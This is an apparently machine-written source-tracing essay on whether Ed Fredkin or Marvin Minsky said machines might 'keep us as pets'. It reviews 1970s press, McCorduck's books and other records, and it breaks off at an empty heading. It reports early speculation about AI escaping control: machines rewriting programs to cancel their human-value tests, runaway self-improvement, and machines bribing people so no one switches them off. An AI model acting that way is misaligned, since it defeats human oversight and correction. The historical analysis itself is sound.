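# Ed Fredkin and the remark that intelligent machines might "keep us as pets"

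## Who Ed Fredkin was and what he is said to have predicted

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American computer scientist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and directed a large computing laboratory there in the early 1970s. He is known mainly for his theory that the universe is literally a computer. He also talked to reporters about artificial intelligence, and people sometimes credit him with a bleak forecast in the press of the 1970s and 1980s that intelligent machines would quickly outgrow human beings and then keep them as pets or ignore them. Did Fredkin say that machines might keep us as pets, and if so, where?

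The forecast contains three claims. The first is that once machines reach something like human intelligence, they will soon be far beyond it. The second is that they will ignore us, because they will have little to say to creatures so much slower than themselves. The third is that they might keep us as pets.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A person can expect machines to improve very fast and still expect them to remain obedient tools. Being ignored is nearly the opposite of being a pet, since a dog's owner feeds it, shuts it in at night and notices when it is ill. A remark by Fredkin about machines that barely speak to people therefore does not show whether he also said they might keep us as pets.

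Fredkin made versions of the first two claims in interviews from the late 1970s. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed the third, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets", to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research and Fredkin's colleague at MIT, in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970). Searches have so far found no article, book or recording in which Fredkin says it.

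### Why reporters went to Fredkin

Fredkin came to computers through the Air Force. He entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952 to study physics and did almost no homework. Robert Wright (1988) writes in *Did the Universe Just Happen?*, a profile for *The Atlantic Monthly*, that Fredkin flunked out in his sophomore year. Fredkin told Gardner Hendrie (2006) in *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* that he left "prior to being thrown out." When he left in 1954, the draft was still running and he already knew how to fly, so he joined the Air Force and trained as a fighter pilot.

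His friend Stephen Wolfram says in *Programmer of the Universe* that asthma had grounded Fredkin by 1956. That year the Air Force sent him with a group to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to take computing courses. His unit was supposed to test SAGE, a system that used computers to direct U.S. air defense, but the job turned out to require specialists and went to contractors. Fredkin had no assigned work for more than a year. He taught himself to program a new IBM computer down the hall, which was about the size of a large house.

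Fredkin next worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Boston-area consulting firm, under J. C. R. Licklider, who later became an important channel for government money into computing research. Licklider told Wright that Fredkin had struck him at once as "very unusual and probably a genius." He also recalled that Fredkin resigned by coming in one day and announcing that he wanted to make several million dollars in about four years. To do this, Fredkin started Information International, in 1962 according to Wright or 1961 according to Wolfram. The company sold machines that converted images on film into computer-readable data, at $500,000 apiece. Fredkin became a millionaire when it went public in 1968, and he later bought a Caribbean island he had seen in the classified advertisements.

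MIT hired him the same year, although he had no degree, and made him a full professor after barely a year of teaching. He directed Project MAC from 1971 to 1974 (*Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, an obituary from the laboratory's successor, MIT CSAIL). MIT had created the laboratory in the early 1960s, after the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, proposed it. MAC stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multiaccess computer." The second name refers to time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once and which Fredkin worked to improve as director. Minsky, whom Darrach introduced to *Life* readers as a Project MAC man, had a central part in founding the laboratory.

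When a Caltech publication ran some remarks by Fredkin on farm machinery that could look after itself, the byline listed him as professor of computer science and director of Project MAC. He also gave his name to the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 to the creator of the first program to beat a world chess champion. No one had won it when Wright's profile came out in 1988, and Fredkin was hoping to raise the sum to $1 million.

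Fredkin was also good material for journalists. Wright, who spent several days with him on the island, found him oddly hard to doubt in person, even about the creation of the universe. The physicist Richard Feynman told Wright that he thought Fredkin was brilliant and original, if sometimes incautious. Fredkin knew that some scientists hesitated to invite him to conferences in case he said something embarrassing. A remark about machines keeping humans as pets would have suited this reputation, so a reader who sees one attributed to him has little reason to check it.

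Most of Fredkin's ideas spread by word of mouth. In 1960 he published a paper on the trie, a tree-shaped way of storing text that programmers still use, and Wolfram describes it as essentially Fredkin's only academic-style publication for a couple of decades. Evidence of what he said in the 1970s therefore depends heavily on what interviewers, students and friends wrote down.

### Fredkin and Minsky

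By the time *Life* printed the pets line, Fredkin and Minsky had known each other for roughly ten years. Minsky was a consultant at Bolt Beranek and Newman while Fredkin worked there. Roland Silver, who quit the firm with Fredkin in 1961, had been Minsky's roommate at Harvard. Minsky later joined the board of Information International and owned some of its stock by the end of 1967.

Minsky also helped bring Fredkin to MIT. The two began discussing a visiting professorship in 1966, when Fredkin already sat on Project MAC's steering committee. Minsky told Wright that hiring a college dropout was less outlandish than it sounds, because computer science had become a discipline so suddenly that many of its leading people had thin credentials. In 1968 he and Licklider, who was then running Project MAC, persuaded Louis Smullin, the head of electrical engineering, to take the risk of hiring him.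 "We were a growing department and we wanted exciting people," Smullin recalled.

Twenty years later Minsky still praised Fredkin, calling him "Einstein-like" in his ability to reach deep principles by simple routes, and said that most physicists were not the sort who invent new theories. Yet he never accepted the idea Fredkin cared about most, that the universe is a computer. They disagreed about this even after discussing it for years, so Minsky's opinions are a poor guide to Fredkin's, and a quotation from Minsky cannot replace a missing one from Fredkin.

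Fredkin and Minsky were close enough that either may have heard the pets line from the other, and either could have repeated it to a reporter. A writer could just as easily have remembered that an MIT computer scientist said it and supplied the wrong name. Their biographies fit all of these explanations, so finding out who said it requires checking the documents.

### How to trace a quotation

The primary source of a quotation is the article, book or recording in which the words first appeared. An attribution is a later writer's statement that somebody said something, and it may not lead back to a primary source. Most readers encounter most quotations as attributions, so tracing a quotation means finding the source each writer used, until the search reaches the primary source or no earlier source can be found.

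Some of Fredkin's genuine remarks can be traced to a published interview. A 2023 blog post, *Edward Fredkin, Scientist Who Saw the Universe as One Big Computer, Dies!*, includes his comments on how computers will one day converse. The blogger took them from the *New York Times* obituary, which a notice from MIT News confirms was by Alex Williams. Williams took them from an interview Fredkin gave the same newspaper in 1977. Each writer names the previous source, so a reader can go to the 1977 article and see what the reporter asked and what the obituary left out. That article proves what the newspaper printed, but it is only good evidence of what Fredkin said, because the reporter took notes and had limited space.

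A lecture slide from Sacramento State credits an unnamed Stanford Research Institute scientist with the words "You needn't fear intelligent machines. Maybe they'll keep us as pets." The slide has no date and no source. Darrach's *Life* article was about Shaky, a robot at Stanford Research Institute, so the line may be a garbled memory of that article, or it may be a separate remark by somebody else.

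Even firsthand memories of what Fredkin said can be unreliable. In *Remembering Ed Fredkin*, Philip Greenspun (2023) describes a conversation from about 1980, when Greenspun was an MIT undergraduate, and quotes Fredkin as saying, "Computers and AI research should be licensed." Fredkin's reason, as Greenspun recalls it, was that a kid in Brazil might discover how to build an artificial intelligence and become the most powerful person on the planet. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, Fredkin worries about a kid working by himself and about a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador, but he tells McCorduck, "You can't license computers; that never was practical."

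The two accounts can both be true. Fredkin may have thought licensing desirable but hopeless, or he may have changed his mind within a year. But McCorduck's book deserves more weight on what he thought about licensing, because it was in print before or around the time of the conversation Greenspun describes, while Greenspun was writing some forty years later. Greenspun's memory is better evidence that Fredkin feared a lone inventor far from the big laboratories, which closely matches the printed record. An old memory of Fredkin talking about pets would also need to be weighed against what was printed at the time.

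Exact wording therefore matters, but a difference in wording does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Gerald Sussman, Fredkin's longtime colleague at MIT, told the *Times* that Fredkin "had more ideas per day than most people have in a month." In the MIT obituary, Sussman credits him with "more new ideas each day than most people have in a month." Sussman evidently made the same remark twice. Fredkin could likewise have made the pets remark in his own words, which a search for Minsky's sentence would miss.

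The line is grim in *Life*, where becoming pets is what happens if we are lucky, but nearly the same words are reassuring on the Sacramento State slide. Quotewise, a quotation website, also distorts Minsky's remarks in *Life* by joining sentences from different places in the text so that they read as one statement.

The dates of the quotations show who could have been repeating whom. If someone found Fredkin using the pets line in a 1968 interview, he would have a claim to be its author, and Minsky might have borrowed it from him. A 1985 interview would show only that Fredkin said it fifteen years after millions of people could have read it under Minsky's name. Dates also help check the details attached to a quotation. For example, a story in which "the director of Project MAC" gave *Life* the line in 1970 cannot refer to Fredkin, who took the post in 1971.

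A page number lets other people check the line and read the paragraphs around it. Those paragraphs are worth reading here because, right after the pets line, Darrach credits another warning to "the people at Project MAC" without naming them.

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to find the quotation if the quotation existed. Wikiquote's *Edward Fredkin* page contains nothing about pets, but it has only two passages by Fredkin, both from physics papers, published in 1990 and 2004. It also lacks the 1977 remarks from the *New York Times*, which are real, so the absence of the pets remark is almost no evidence that he never made it.

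Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a one in two chance that Fredkin used the pets line somewhere in print. If a search that would find such a printing half the time turns up nothing, the chance falls to one in three. If the search would find it nine times in ten, the chance falls to one in eleven instead. The chance never reaches zero, and repeating a search in the same places barely lowers it, because the second search would miss the quotation for the same reason as the first.

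The searchable record of Fredkin's remarks has large gaps. Many newspapers from the 1970s and 1980s can't be searched freely, and text-recognition errors in scanned pages can keep an article out of search results even when it is online. Lectures and broadcast interviews often left no transcript. Fredkin also did much of his thinking aloud to whoever was in the room, and a reporter from a small paper may have been there taking notes.

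## Minsky's "keep us as pets" remark in Life magazine, 1970

The earliest known printing of the pets line is in Darrach's article about a robot at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), in *Life* for 20 November 1970. A copy of Wikiquote's *Marvin Minsky* page gives the page number as 68, which is consistent with the magazine, where the line falls between the pages numbered 65 and 70.

Minsky's full statement is three sentences long. "Once the computers got control," he begins, "we might never get it back." He adds that human beings "would survive at their sufferance" and ends, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Cyberneticzoo's *1967*, a web page on the robot's history, transcribes "the computers" as "the computer," which leaves "their" and "they" with nothing to refer to.

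### The argument that leads to the pets line

The pets line appears near the end of Darrach's long article. Near the beginning, he quotes Minsky's unconditional forecast that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being," able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then start to educate itself. It would reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later "its powers will be incalculable." Counting from the date of the magazine, the machine would reach average human intelligence between late 1973 and late 1978, and incalculable powers within about a year after that.

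Darrach wondered whether he had fallen for science fiction, so he asked other people working on artificial intelligence. Many thought the timetable wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply, which meant 1985. He writes that all of them agreed the machine would come, but he does not name them or say how many he asked. A few pages later he mentions experts who seriously doubt that circuits will ever reproduce the finer workings of the mind, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that everyone agreed.

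Both deadlines passed without such a machine. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the article under Darrach's name, not Minsky's, as its example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner."

Most of the article's later pages are about how a very intelligent machine might become uncontrollable. Darrach starts with programs that write programs. At Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had grown tired of writing a new program for each chemistry problem, and they were trying to teach their computer to write the programs itself. Lederberg believed that computers would soon be able to do this in any field.

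Minsky tells Darrach that we have no guarantee machines will consider our best interests unless we provide one, and that doing so will be hard. Engineers could program a supercomputer to test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a machine that writes its own programs could presumably write one that cancels the test. Darrach adds that the machine could do this without malice.

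Darrach credits the next step only to "the men at Project MAC." They reason that a computer able to program a computer will soon lead to one that can design and build a better computer, "and so on indefinitely." Minsky says he is afraid "the spiral could get out of control." People could try to watch the machines, but Darrach writes that the larger computers of 1970 were already hard to monitor.

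On this account, governments might be unwilling to switch the machines off, because by then too much would depend on them. Darrach lists what would have broken down in 1970 if someone had disconnected the computers: telephones, power grids, airlines, the mail and the distribution of food. He reports that AI experts expected planners to hand over almost complete control of the economy, and that the Department of Defense might have to let machines direct military policy to keep up. Minsky compares switching off such a system to cutting off a country's food supply. He also says that the Russians were only about three years behind, so the United States would be at their mercy if it switched off its system.

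Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert therefore believed that people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential to survival. Darrach then describes their concern that a computer running the economy or the nuclear defenses could destroy the social order, or mankind, if it ever "rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation." Minsky's three sentences follow immediately.

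### What the line means in its place

In context, the pets line is a warning about losing control. For it to come true, people would have to hand over vital systems before they knew how to control them, and a machine would then have to put its efficiency ahead of its ethics. "Lucky" is relative to the worse outcome Darrach has just raised, in which the computer destroys mankind. Darrach opens the next paragraph with "even if no such catastrophe were to occur," so he counted life as a pet as part of the catastrophe.

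Unlike Minsky's remark, the prediction that people credit to Fredkin does not depend on anyone making a mistake first. Minsky did make an unconditional forecast in *Life*, but it was about how soon the machines would arrive, and it appears many pages away from the remark about pets.

The magazine's layout made this easy to miss. *Life* also printed the pets line in display type, in quotation marks but without naming the speaker. The same page has a photograph of the robot and one of the SRI scientists who built it, facing each other. Anyone leafing through the issue would have seen the line without Minsky's name or the scenario that leads up to it, and could easily have taken the man in the photograph for the speaker. The Sacramento State slide that credits an SRI scientist may come from this mistake, though nothing proves it. Another display heading turns one item from Minsky's forecast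 into a flat statement that computers "will be playing office politics."

After the pets line, Darrach asks whether the human brain is now out of date. "And why not?" Minsky replies, since the brain is "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat." Darrach notes that he was smiling. Minsky then says he had told people at the Pentagon, which was paying for most AI research, "again and again" that the field was entering "very dangerous country," but that they did not seem to understand. Darrach does not report whom Minsky warned, when, or what he asked them to do, and the only evidence for the warnings is Darrach's record of what Minsky said.

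### How far to trust Darrach

Darrach made mistakes that a quick check would have caught. He credits the theory behind computing to "a mathematician named Ronald Turing," meaning Alan Turing, and says he proved that a computer can process any kind of information "like a brain." Turing had shown that a single machine could carry out any procedure that someone can write as exact instructions, but not that brains work the same way. The article also misspells the name of the robot Shakey.

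Getting a first name wrong is only weak evidence that a reporter misquotes people. His account of the robot is a better test of his accuracy, because he says he watched it work, and its builders left their own descriptions to compare with his.

In his opening scene, a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolls out of the room and down a corridor at about four miles an hour, while the two men hurry to keep up. It stops at every open door to look inside, and in the fourth room it finds the platform, which is too high for its wheels. It pushes a ramp into place, detects that only one corner is touching, nudges the ramp until the gap closes, and drives up to push the block off.

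The central trick is real. Photographs reproduced in Cyberneticzoo's *1967* show the robot with the block and the raised platform on 7 October 1969, a year before the article. SRI's account of the task has the same order, ramp and ending, and even some of Darrach's manner, as when it says that Shakey "realized that he could not reach the box." But it mentions no corridor or row of doors. Shakey simply looks around and finds a ramp. SRI Alumni's *AlumNews* (2017) describes the robot's surroundings as simple, "a flat floor with blocks" in its way. Perhaps SRI staged a more elaborate demonstration for a visiting reporter, or perhaps Darrach embellished the walk.

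He also describes the robot's head swinging through a full circle, and a photograph supports this description. It shows a long loop of cable around the robot's neck, which suggests to Cyberneticzoo's writer that the head turned a good deal before the builders fitted braces that stopped it.

Darrach's claims about what the robot could do next are much harder to defend. He writes that the team's leaders thought Shakey could do far more, and that with the right devices and some advance instructions it could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and laying planks across crevices. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes a machine capable of planning, finding routes and "the rearranging of simple objects." Another magazine-style caption from about 1970, also on the Cyberneticzoo page, is far more careful than *Life*. Its writer reports only that people at SRI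 believed such robots "could someday explore dangerous environments," and gives Mars as an example.

Some of the excitement came from the laboratory. SRI's funding proposal of December 1965 set a long-range goal of machines that could gather information in hostile territory between 1970 and 1980, and that could design experiments to test their own picture of the world. Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that the team finished a first version late in 1969 and then replaced practically everything except the vehicle's hardware by the end of 1971. Darrach wrote as if the machine needed only accessories to be ready for the moon, when its builders were about to redo most of it.

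His substantive errors therefore tend to make the story more dramatic. That is a reason to suspect that he made his quotations more dramatic too, but a much weaker reason to think he invented one. He quoted Minsky directly and by name in a magazine that Minsky's colleagues could easily buy, which is good evidence that Minsky said something close to the quoted words.

### Whether Minsky meant it

The timetable is the more doubtful of the two quotations. In 1967, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky had said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." Three to eight years is much shorter, and his own work gave little reason for the change. In the autumn of 1970 he and Papert were starting a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took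 a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Even if the project had gone perfectly, the computer would have mastered nursery rhymes in 1972, only a year before the timetable's earliest date for a machine that could read Shakespeare.

American Heritage also reports that by 1982 Minsky admitted AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The magazine is not an ideal source, since it prints a garbled version of the pets remark alongside the 1967 forecast.

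Minsky may really have given Darrach the short timetable without expecting to be held to it. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, the journalist John Horgan recalls that before he interviewed Minsky, a former associate pleaded with him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances." The associate advised Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant them, and said "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." Darrach writes that Minsky gave the timetable "with quiet certitude," but does not say that he asked Minsky to repeat it, or the remark about pets.

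Writers often say that Minsky later disowned what *Life* printed, but searches have found no such statement in his own words. If one turns up, it will matter which quotation he rejected, because he could have denied the three-to-eight-year prediction and still stood by the warning about pets.

The warning fits what Minsky wrote later. A post, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, traces his interest in the risks of AI at least to the 1980s, and in particular to his 1983 afterword for Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. This makes it more plausible that he was worried in 1970, but it doesn't confirm that he made the remark about pets.

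### The unnamed men at Project MAC

The article doesn't name Fredkin, though he could be one of its anonymous sources. Darrach attributes the idea of machines that build better machines to "the men at Project MAC," and he credits "the people at Project MAC" with the prediction that a machine cleverer than man would badly damage our sense of our own worth. Fredkin already had long ties to the laboratory, and he later discussed runaway improvement with interviewers. But Darrach names only two MIT researchers, Minsky and Papert, and "the men" may be just those two. There is no basis in the article for crediting Fredkin with any part of it, and the pets line is not among the anonymous remarks.

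One later writer does attribute the pets remark to Fredkin. In *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her life among AI researchers, McCorduck (2019) writes that "more than forty years ago" Fredkin, then at MIT, said he expected mature AIs to find humans dull, and "maybe they'd keep us as pets." She is paraphrasing him and gives no source. Her account still deserves more attention than an anonymous slide, because she talked with Fredkin in the 1970s for *Machines Who Think* and could be remembering what he told her. But she also interviewed others in the MIT group for that book, and after four decades she could have attributed someone else's joke to him. Even if her memory is right, her date covers any year before about 1979, so Fredkin may have said it before *Life* printed Minsky's version or after reading it there.

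## What Fredkin is on record as saying, 1975 to 1988

Five sources from 1975 to 1988 (a talk, a newspaper interview, a book, a television clip and a magazine profile) are much closer than McCorduck's memoir to what Fredkin said at the time.

### Household robots and feathers

In March 1975, while visiting Caltech, Fredkin spoke at a workshop there on robots. The university's magazine, *Engineering and Science*, printed part of the talk that spring in *Speaking . . . Robotics* (Fredkin and Coles, 1975). Fredkin begins by saying that he has "a pet area in robotics," the household robot. Anyone who searches for his name and "pet" may therefore find this text, but "pet" here only means "favorite."

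The robot would first learn to clean floors. Its owner would attach a handle to it and vacuum a room, and the robot would later try to roughly repeat this when nobody was around. If it kept missing a dirty spot, the owner would reattach the handle and show it. In time it might learn to take stray socks to the laundry room. At night it would patrol the house for burst pipes, fires and burglars. Fredkin had long wondered what it should do about a burglar, since the police might arrive too late and shooting him had "bad implications." He decided that it should "crouch in a dark corner and bark ferociously," so the robot in this talk resembles a pet more than its owner does.

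Fredkin thought a manufacturer could make the robot for $25,000, and that the owners of about a million large houses would want one at that price because a servant cost more. He expected a market of more than a trillion dollars over thirty years. A million robots at $25,000 come to only $25 billion, so nearly all of that trillion depended on the price falling until ordinary families bought them too.

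Fredkin also predicted that in 20 to 25 years, or between 1995 and 2000, there would be autonomous machines "doing things beyond our expectations." This is the closest he comes in the talk to saying that machines will outgrow us, but his examples are only machines that notice when they are overheating or need a bearing oiled. He says nothing there about machines ignoring people or keeping them as pets.

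The magazine printed an excerpt by L. Stephen Coles of SRI directly after Fredkin's, and a careless reader could mistake it for more of Fredkin's. Coles expected computers to have "their own autonomous internal objectives" and to use the word "I" properly, perhaps in 50 to 100 years. Fredkin soon also talked about machines with their own goals, but he meant goals that their makers did not choose, whereas the objectives Coles described depend on how people have programmed the machine.

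In 1977 Fredkin told the *New York Times* that we can fly without understanding feathers. He was replying to people who think nobody can build an intelligent machine before finding out how the brain works. The remark is not about what the machine would do once built, so it supports none of the three claims. A search did not find the article itself, and later writers repeat only a few lines of the interview. It is still the most likely press source for a pets remark, because it was about intelligent machines and appeared in a national newspaper in the right decade.

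### Sam and George

McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) contains the fullest record of Fredkin's views. He asks her to imagine two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, standing next to each other so that they can exchange information at a very high rate. A person walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Sam replies, "Things in general," because he has no way to explain. Fredkin guesses that before the person has finished the question, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. He therefore expects "very little communication between machines and humans," and none at all "unless the machines condescend to talk to us" about something that interests us.

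This is good evidence for the second claim, although "ignore" is slightly misleading because Sam does answer. Fredkin's point is that a machine so much faster than we are could not tell us what it was doing, even if it was perfectly polite. He presents all of this as a guess.

The numbers are clearly not meant as a calculation. Suppose a hundred billion people have lived and each spoke a hundred million words. Sam would have to talk more than a billion billion times as fast as a person to get through that many words in the two or three seconds the question takes. Elsewhere in the book, Fredkin describes a machine as "a million times smarter" than its owner. If that meant a million times faster, Sam would get through about a month of ordinary conversation while the visitor was speaking, so human company would still be very slow.

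A very fast machine could keep up a conversation with a person while using almost none of its time, so our slowness alone doesn't show that the machines would stop talking to us. Whether they would depends on their goals. Fredkin told McCorduck that "no matter what we do" there will eventually be artificial intelligences with independent goals, but then allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this. He did think it would be "very hard" to keep a machine as a slave when it was so much smarter than its owner.

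Fredkin was plainest about the first claim, that machines would rapidly outgrow humans. He said that once artificial intelligences start getting smart, they will be "very smart very fast," and that what took human society tens of thousands of years will take them "a matter of hours." Minsky had allowed months in his *Life* forecast, so Fredkin's prediction about speed was much more extreme.

Fredkin also came close to the image of people as pets. He said a machine could make sure nobody ever pulled its plug, whatever its real motives, because it could "toss us a few tidbits, like the cure for this and that." People toss tidbits to dogs and condescend to talk to them about things that interest dogs. Someone who heard Fredkin say this could easily have remembered it as a comparison to pets, and that might be what happened to McCorduck. In her 2019 paraphrase, the machines find humans dull,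 which is close to what Fredkin said about Sam and George, and only then does she mention pets. The pets are not in the passages of the 1979 book that later writers have reposted, but the remark could be in the parts those passages leave out.

### Why he thought the research should continue

Fredkin was not asking anyone to stop. His reasons are scattered over several answers in McCorduck's book, and put in order they make an argument with five premises:

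1. Computers are getting so cheap that almost anyone will soon own enough hardware to build an artificial intelligence.
2. One brilliant person, relying on what others have done, could then build it in private.
3. No law can prevent this.
4. Once a machine becomes smart it will become vastly smarter within hours, so whoever builds the first one may suddenly have immense power.
5. People will find it very hard to control such a machine or to switch it off.

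Fredkin concluded that giving up the research would not prevent artificial intelligence and would leave it to whoever carried on. He thought the only reasonable course was to develop it in the way that "promises to be best for all of society."

To support the first premise, he pointed out that a five-dollar machine was now better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. This millionfold drop means that the price of the same computing power had halved about once a year. He thought that a paper boy would soon be able to save up for the necessary machine in a month, and that the big government-funded laboratories were "only a temporary phase."

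On the third premise, he said that a ban might work only if governments suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offense worldwide. He was answering Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who argued that computers should not do certain things. Fredkin said that what Weizenbaum wanted amounted to "bringing time to a halt."

Fredkin's main reply to anyone who wanted to stop the research was that someone else would do it. He said the Russians were "working on it like crazy," not because they were evil but because they saw, as he did, that the first to build such a machine could influence the whole world. His other example was a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador, whom only another artificial intelligence would be able to detect. He said society needed a defense, and admitted that "the means are the very same things we're protecting ourselves against."

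He made a similar objection to John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, who had suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do. Fredkin said this assumes that the good guys have one first, and they might not. He also did not seem to assume that his own profession was safe. He thought that if the breakthrough came at Stanford, the danger was that the laboratory, rather than the United States, might take over the world.

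"Someone else will" is a good reason to think that one laboratory's withdrawal would not prevent artificial intelligence, but a weaker reason for that laboratory to carry on. Fredkin's lone genius in Ecuador relies on other people's work, so every result that a responsible laboratory publishes also helps him. The fifth premise is a bigger problem for the argument, because if nobody can control a machine that is vastly smarter than its makers, it matters much less whether the good guys build it first. The conclusion holds only if careful builders are more likely than careless ones to make a machine that treats people well. Fredkin seems to have believed this, since he said there were "ways to minimize all this," but the reposted passages do not include them.

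The third premise depends heavily on the first. Police cannot search every house for a machine that a paper boy can afford. But if building an artificial intelligence takes a giant facility, governments can find the facility and inspect it or shut it down, and Weizenbaum's position looks much less hopeless.

By 2026 the first premise had held up poorly. Computing power had kept getting cheaper, but the leading companies were spending many billions of dollars a year on data centers, far more than a paper boy could save. The fourth premise had not come true either, since no machine had made thousands of years of progress in a few hours. Fredkin could have replied that the machines were not yet smart enough for this to start.

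Fredkin complained to McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry in this way. He said some colleagues told him that he was right, but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. Others advised him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligence was coming, which he thought would be too late. But in the same chapter, Minsky tells McCorduck that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether artificial intelligence will turn out to be "a huge disaster some day" or one of the best events in the universe.

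### On television and in *The Atlantic*

Three years later, Fredkin sounded delighted as he discussed artificial intelligence on camera. In the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982), a clip from the science series *Horizon* dated 21 March 1982, he names three great events in history: the creation of the universe; the appearance of life, which he calls an "almost magical organising principle"; and the appearance of artificial intelligence, which he calls "equal in importance." He describes artificial intelligence as a very different kind of life, with possibilities for intellectual achievement "that are hard for us to imagine."

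This gives some support to the first claim, since he evidently expected machines to achieve things we cannot picture. He does not say how fast they would do so or how they would treat us. The clip lasts 54 seconds, and the interviewer, having just heard him rank artificial intelligence with the origin of life, probably asked what it meant for human beings. Any answer would be elsewhere in the programme or in footage that the BBC did not use.

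Wright's April 1988 profile in *The Atlantic Monthly* is by far the longest of the five documents on Fredkin himself, but it has almost nothing on this subject. The closest it comes is a remark, in Wright's words rather than Fredkin's, that Fredkin "believes strongly that intelligence can be mechanized without limit." The remark is about how far machine intelligence can go, not how quickly, and it is compatible with machines that do exactly what we tell them.

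Fredkin did most of the talking at meals over several days, but Wright had gone to the island to hear about the theory that the universe is a computer, and he kept bringing Fredkin back to it. When intelligence does come up, Fredkin is usually talking about the cosmos. He tells Wright that computation, which in his view includes intelligence, is "a much more universal thing than people think," and that the universe itself seems to be the consequence of something intelligent. The profile is therefore only weak evidence that he had lost interest in the dangers he described to McCorduck, and even weaker evidence that he never talked about pets.

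### Where searches have looked

Four general web searches that paired Fredkin's name with pets found no such remark by him, but they did find an AIWS page that credits the line to Minsky. The table lists the places where Fredkin himself might have made the remark and how thoroughly each was searched.

| Source | Part covered | Pets remark by Fredkin |
|---|---|---|
| *Speaking . . . Robotics*, 1975 | The whole printed excerpt | None |
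| *New York Times* interview, 1977 | Lines repeated by later writers | None in those lines |
| McCorduck, 1979 | Reposted passages | None in those passages |
| BBC, 1982 | One clip, with its transcript | None in the clip |
| Wright, 1988 | The whole profile | None |

Wright also wrote about Fredkin in a book, *Three Scientists and Their Gods*, which also covers the biologist Edward Wilson and the economist Kenneth Boulding. A review in the *London Review of Books* presents all three men as looking for a theory that explains everything. The chapters on Fredkin are therefore probably about physics, like the profile, but they are longer and could include a passing remark about machines. Their full text still needs to be searched.

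The same is true of newspaper archives, *Time* magazine's coverage in 1980, and the books of interviews with computer scientists published in the 1980s. The archives matter most for the claim about the press, because a remark to a local reporter might never have appeared in a book. Fredkin was also president of Boston's CBS television affiliate for a time in the early 1980s, which gave local journalists another reason to write about him.

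The complete text of *Machines Who Think* and Wright's *The God Test* (2026) look like the most promising books. The first may contain the remark that McCorduck paraphrased in 2019. In the second, Wright returns to artificial intelligence after four decades, and the final chapter, which starts on page 275, is titled "Fredkin's Mission." Wright's profile left out almost everything Fredkin may have told him about machines and people, so this chapter could be the first place any of it appears in print.

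## How the pets line circulated and how Fredkin could be confused with Minsky

Since 1970 writers have reworded the pets line, redated it and applied it to new subjects, but nearly all have credited it to Minsky. McCorduck's 2019 memoir is the only known text that credits Fredkin with the idea.

### From *Life* to the radio

Searches have found very little use of the line in the 1970s press. The closest match is a skeptical 1974 magazine article, which a blog reposted as *Computers aren't so smart, after all (1974)* (2023). Its writer mentions that Minsky called the brain a "meat computer" in *Life*, already shortening the wording Darrach printed, but leaves out the remark about pets.

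The omission is a little surprising, because a line about computers deciding to keep us as pets would have suited the argument even better than the Minsky example the writer used. The writer had gone to MIT to play the chess program MacHack and had learned to beat it by keeping the position quiet until the program rushed forward and collapsed. The writer asks why the public nevertheless believed in "superbrain coups d'etat," and answers that researchers and the public meant different things by intelligence. When Minsky compared the brain to a computer, he meant that both obey natural laws, but people took him to mean that computers have free will. Perhaps the pets line was not yet the part of Darrach's article that people remembered, although one writer's choice is weak evidence for that.

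The philosopher John Searle (1984) repeated the line on BBC radio in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a Reith Lecture of 14 November 1984. He said Minsky expected the next generation of computers to be so intelligent that we would "be lucky if they're willing to keep us around the house as household pets." *The Listener* printed the Reith Lectures every week, so this version probably appeared in the press too. Searches have found no other use from the 1980s, and Searle gave no source. He may have been quoting *Life* from memory, or Minsky may have made the joke again somewhere else.

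In *Life*, the machines might keep us as pets only after we lose control of them. Searle dropped that condition, so that intelligence alone was enough, and he added a date. He cited the remark as one of several exaggerated claims made for the view that a computer with the right program has a mind. He rejected that view because he thought a program only shuffles symbols. He compared the computer to a person locked in a room who can answer questions in Chinese by following a good enough rulebook, without understanding a word of it.

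Minsky's warning does not depend on whether that argument is right. A machine that runs a country's food supply could have people at its mercy whether or not it understands anything. Searle called the claims he had quoted "preposterous," and the pets line does look preposterous when readers can't see what was supposed to go wrong first.

### New dates and new occasions

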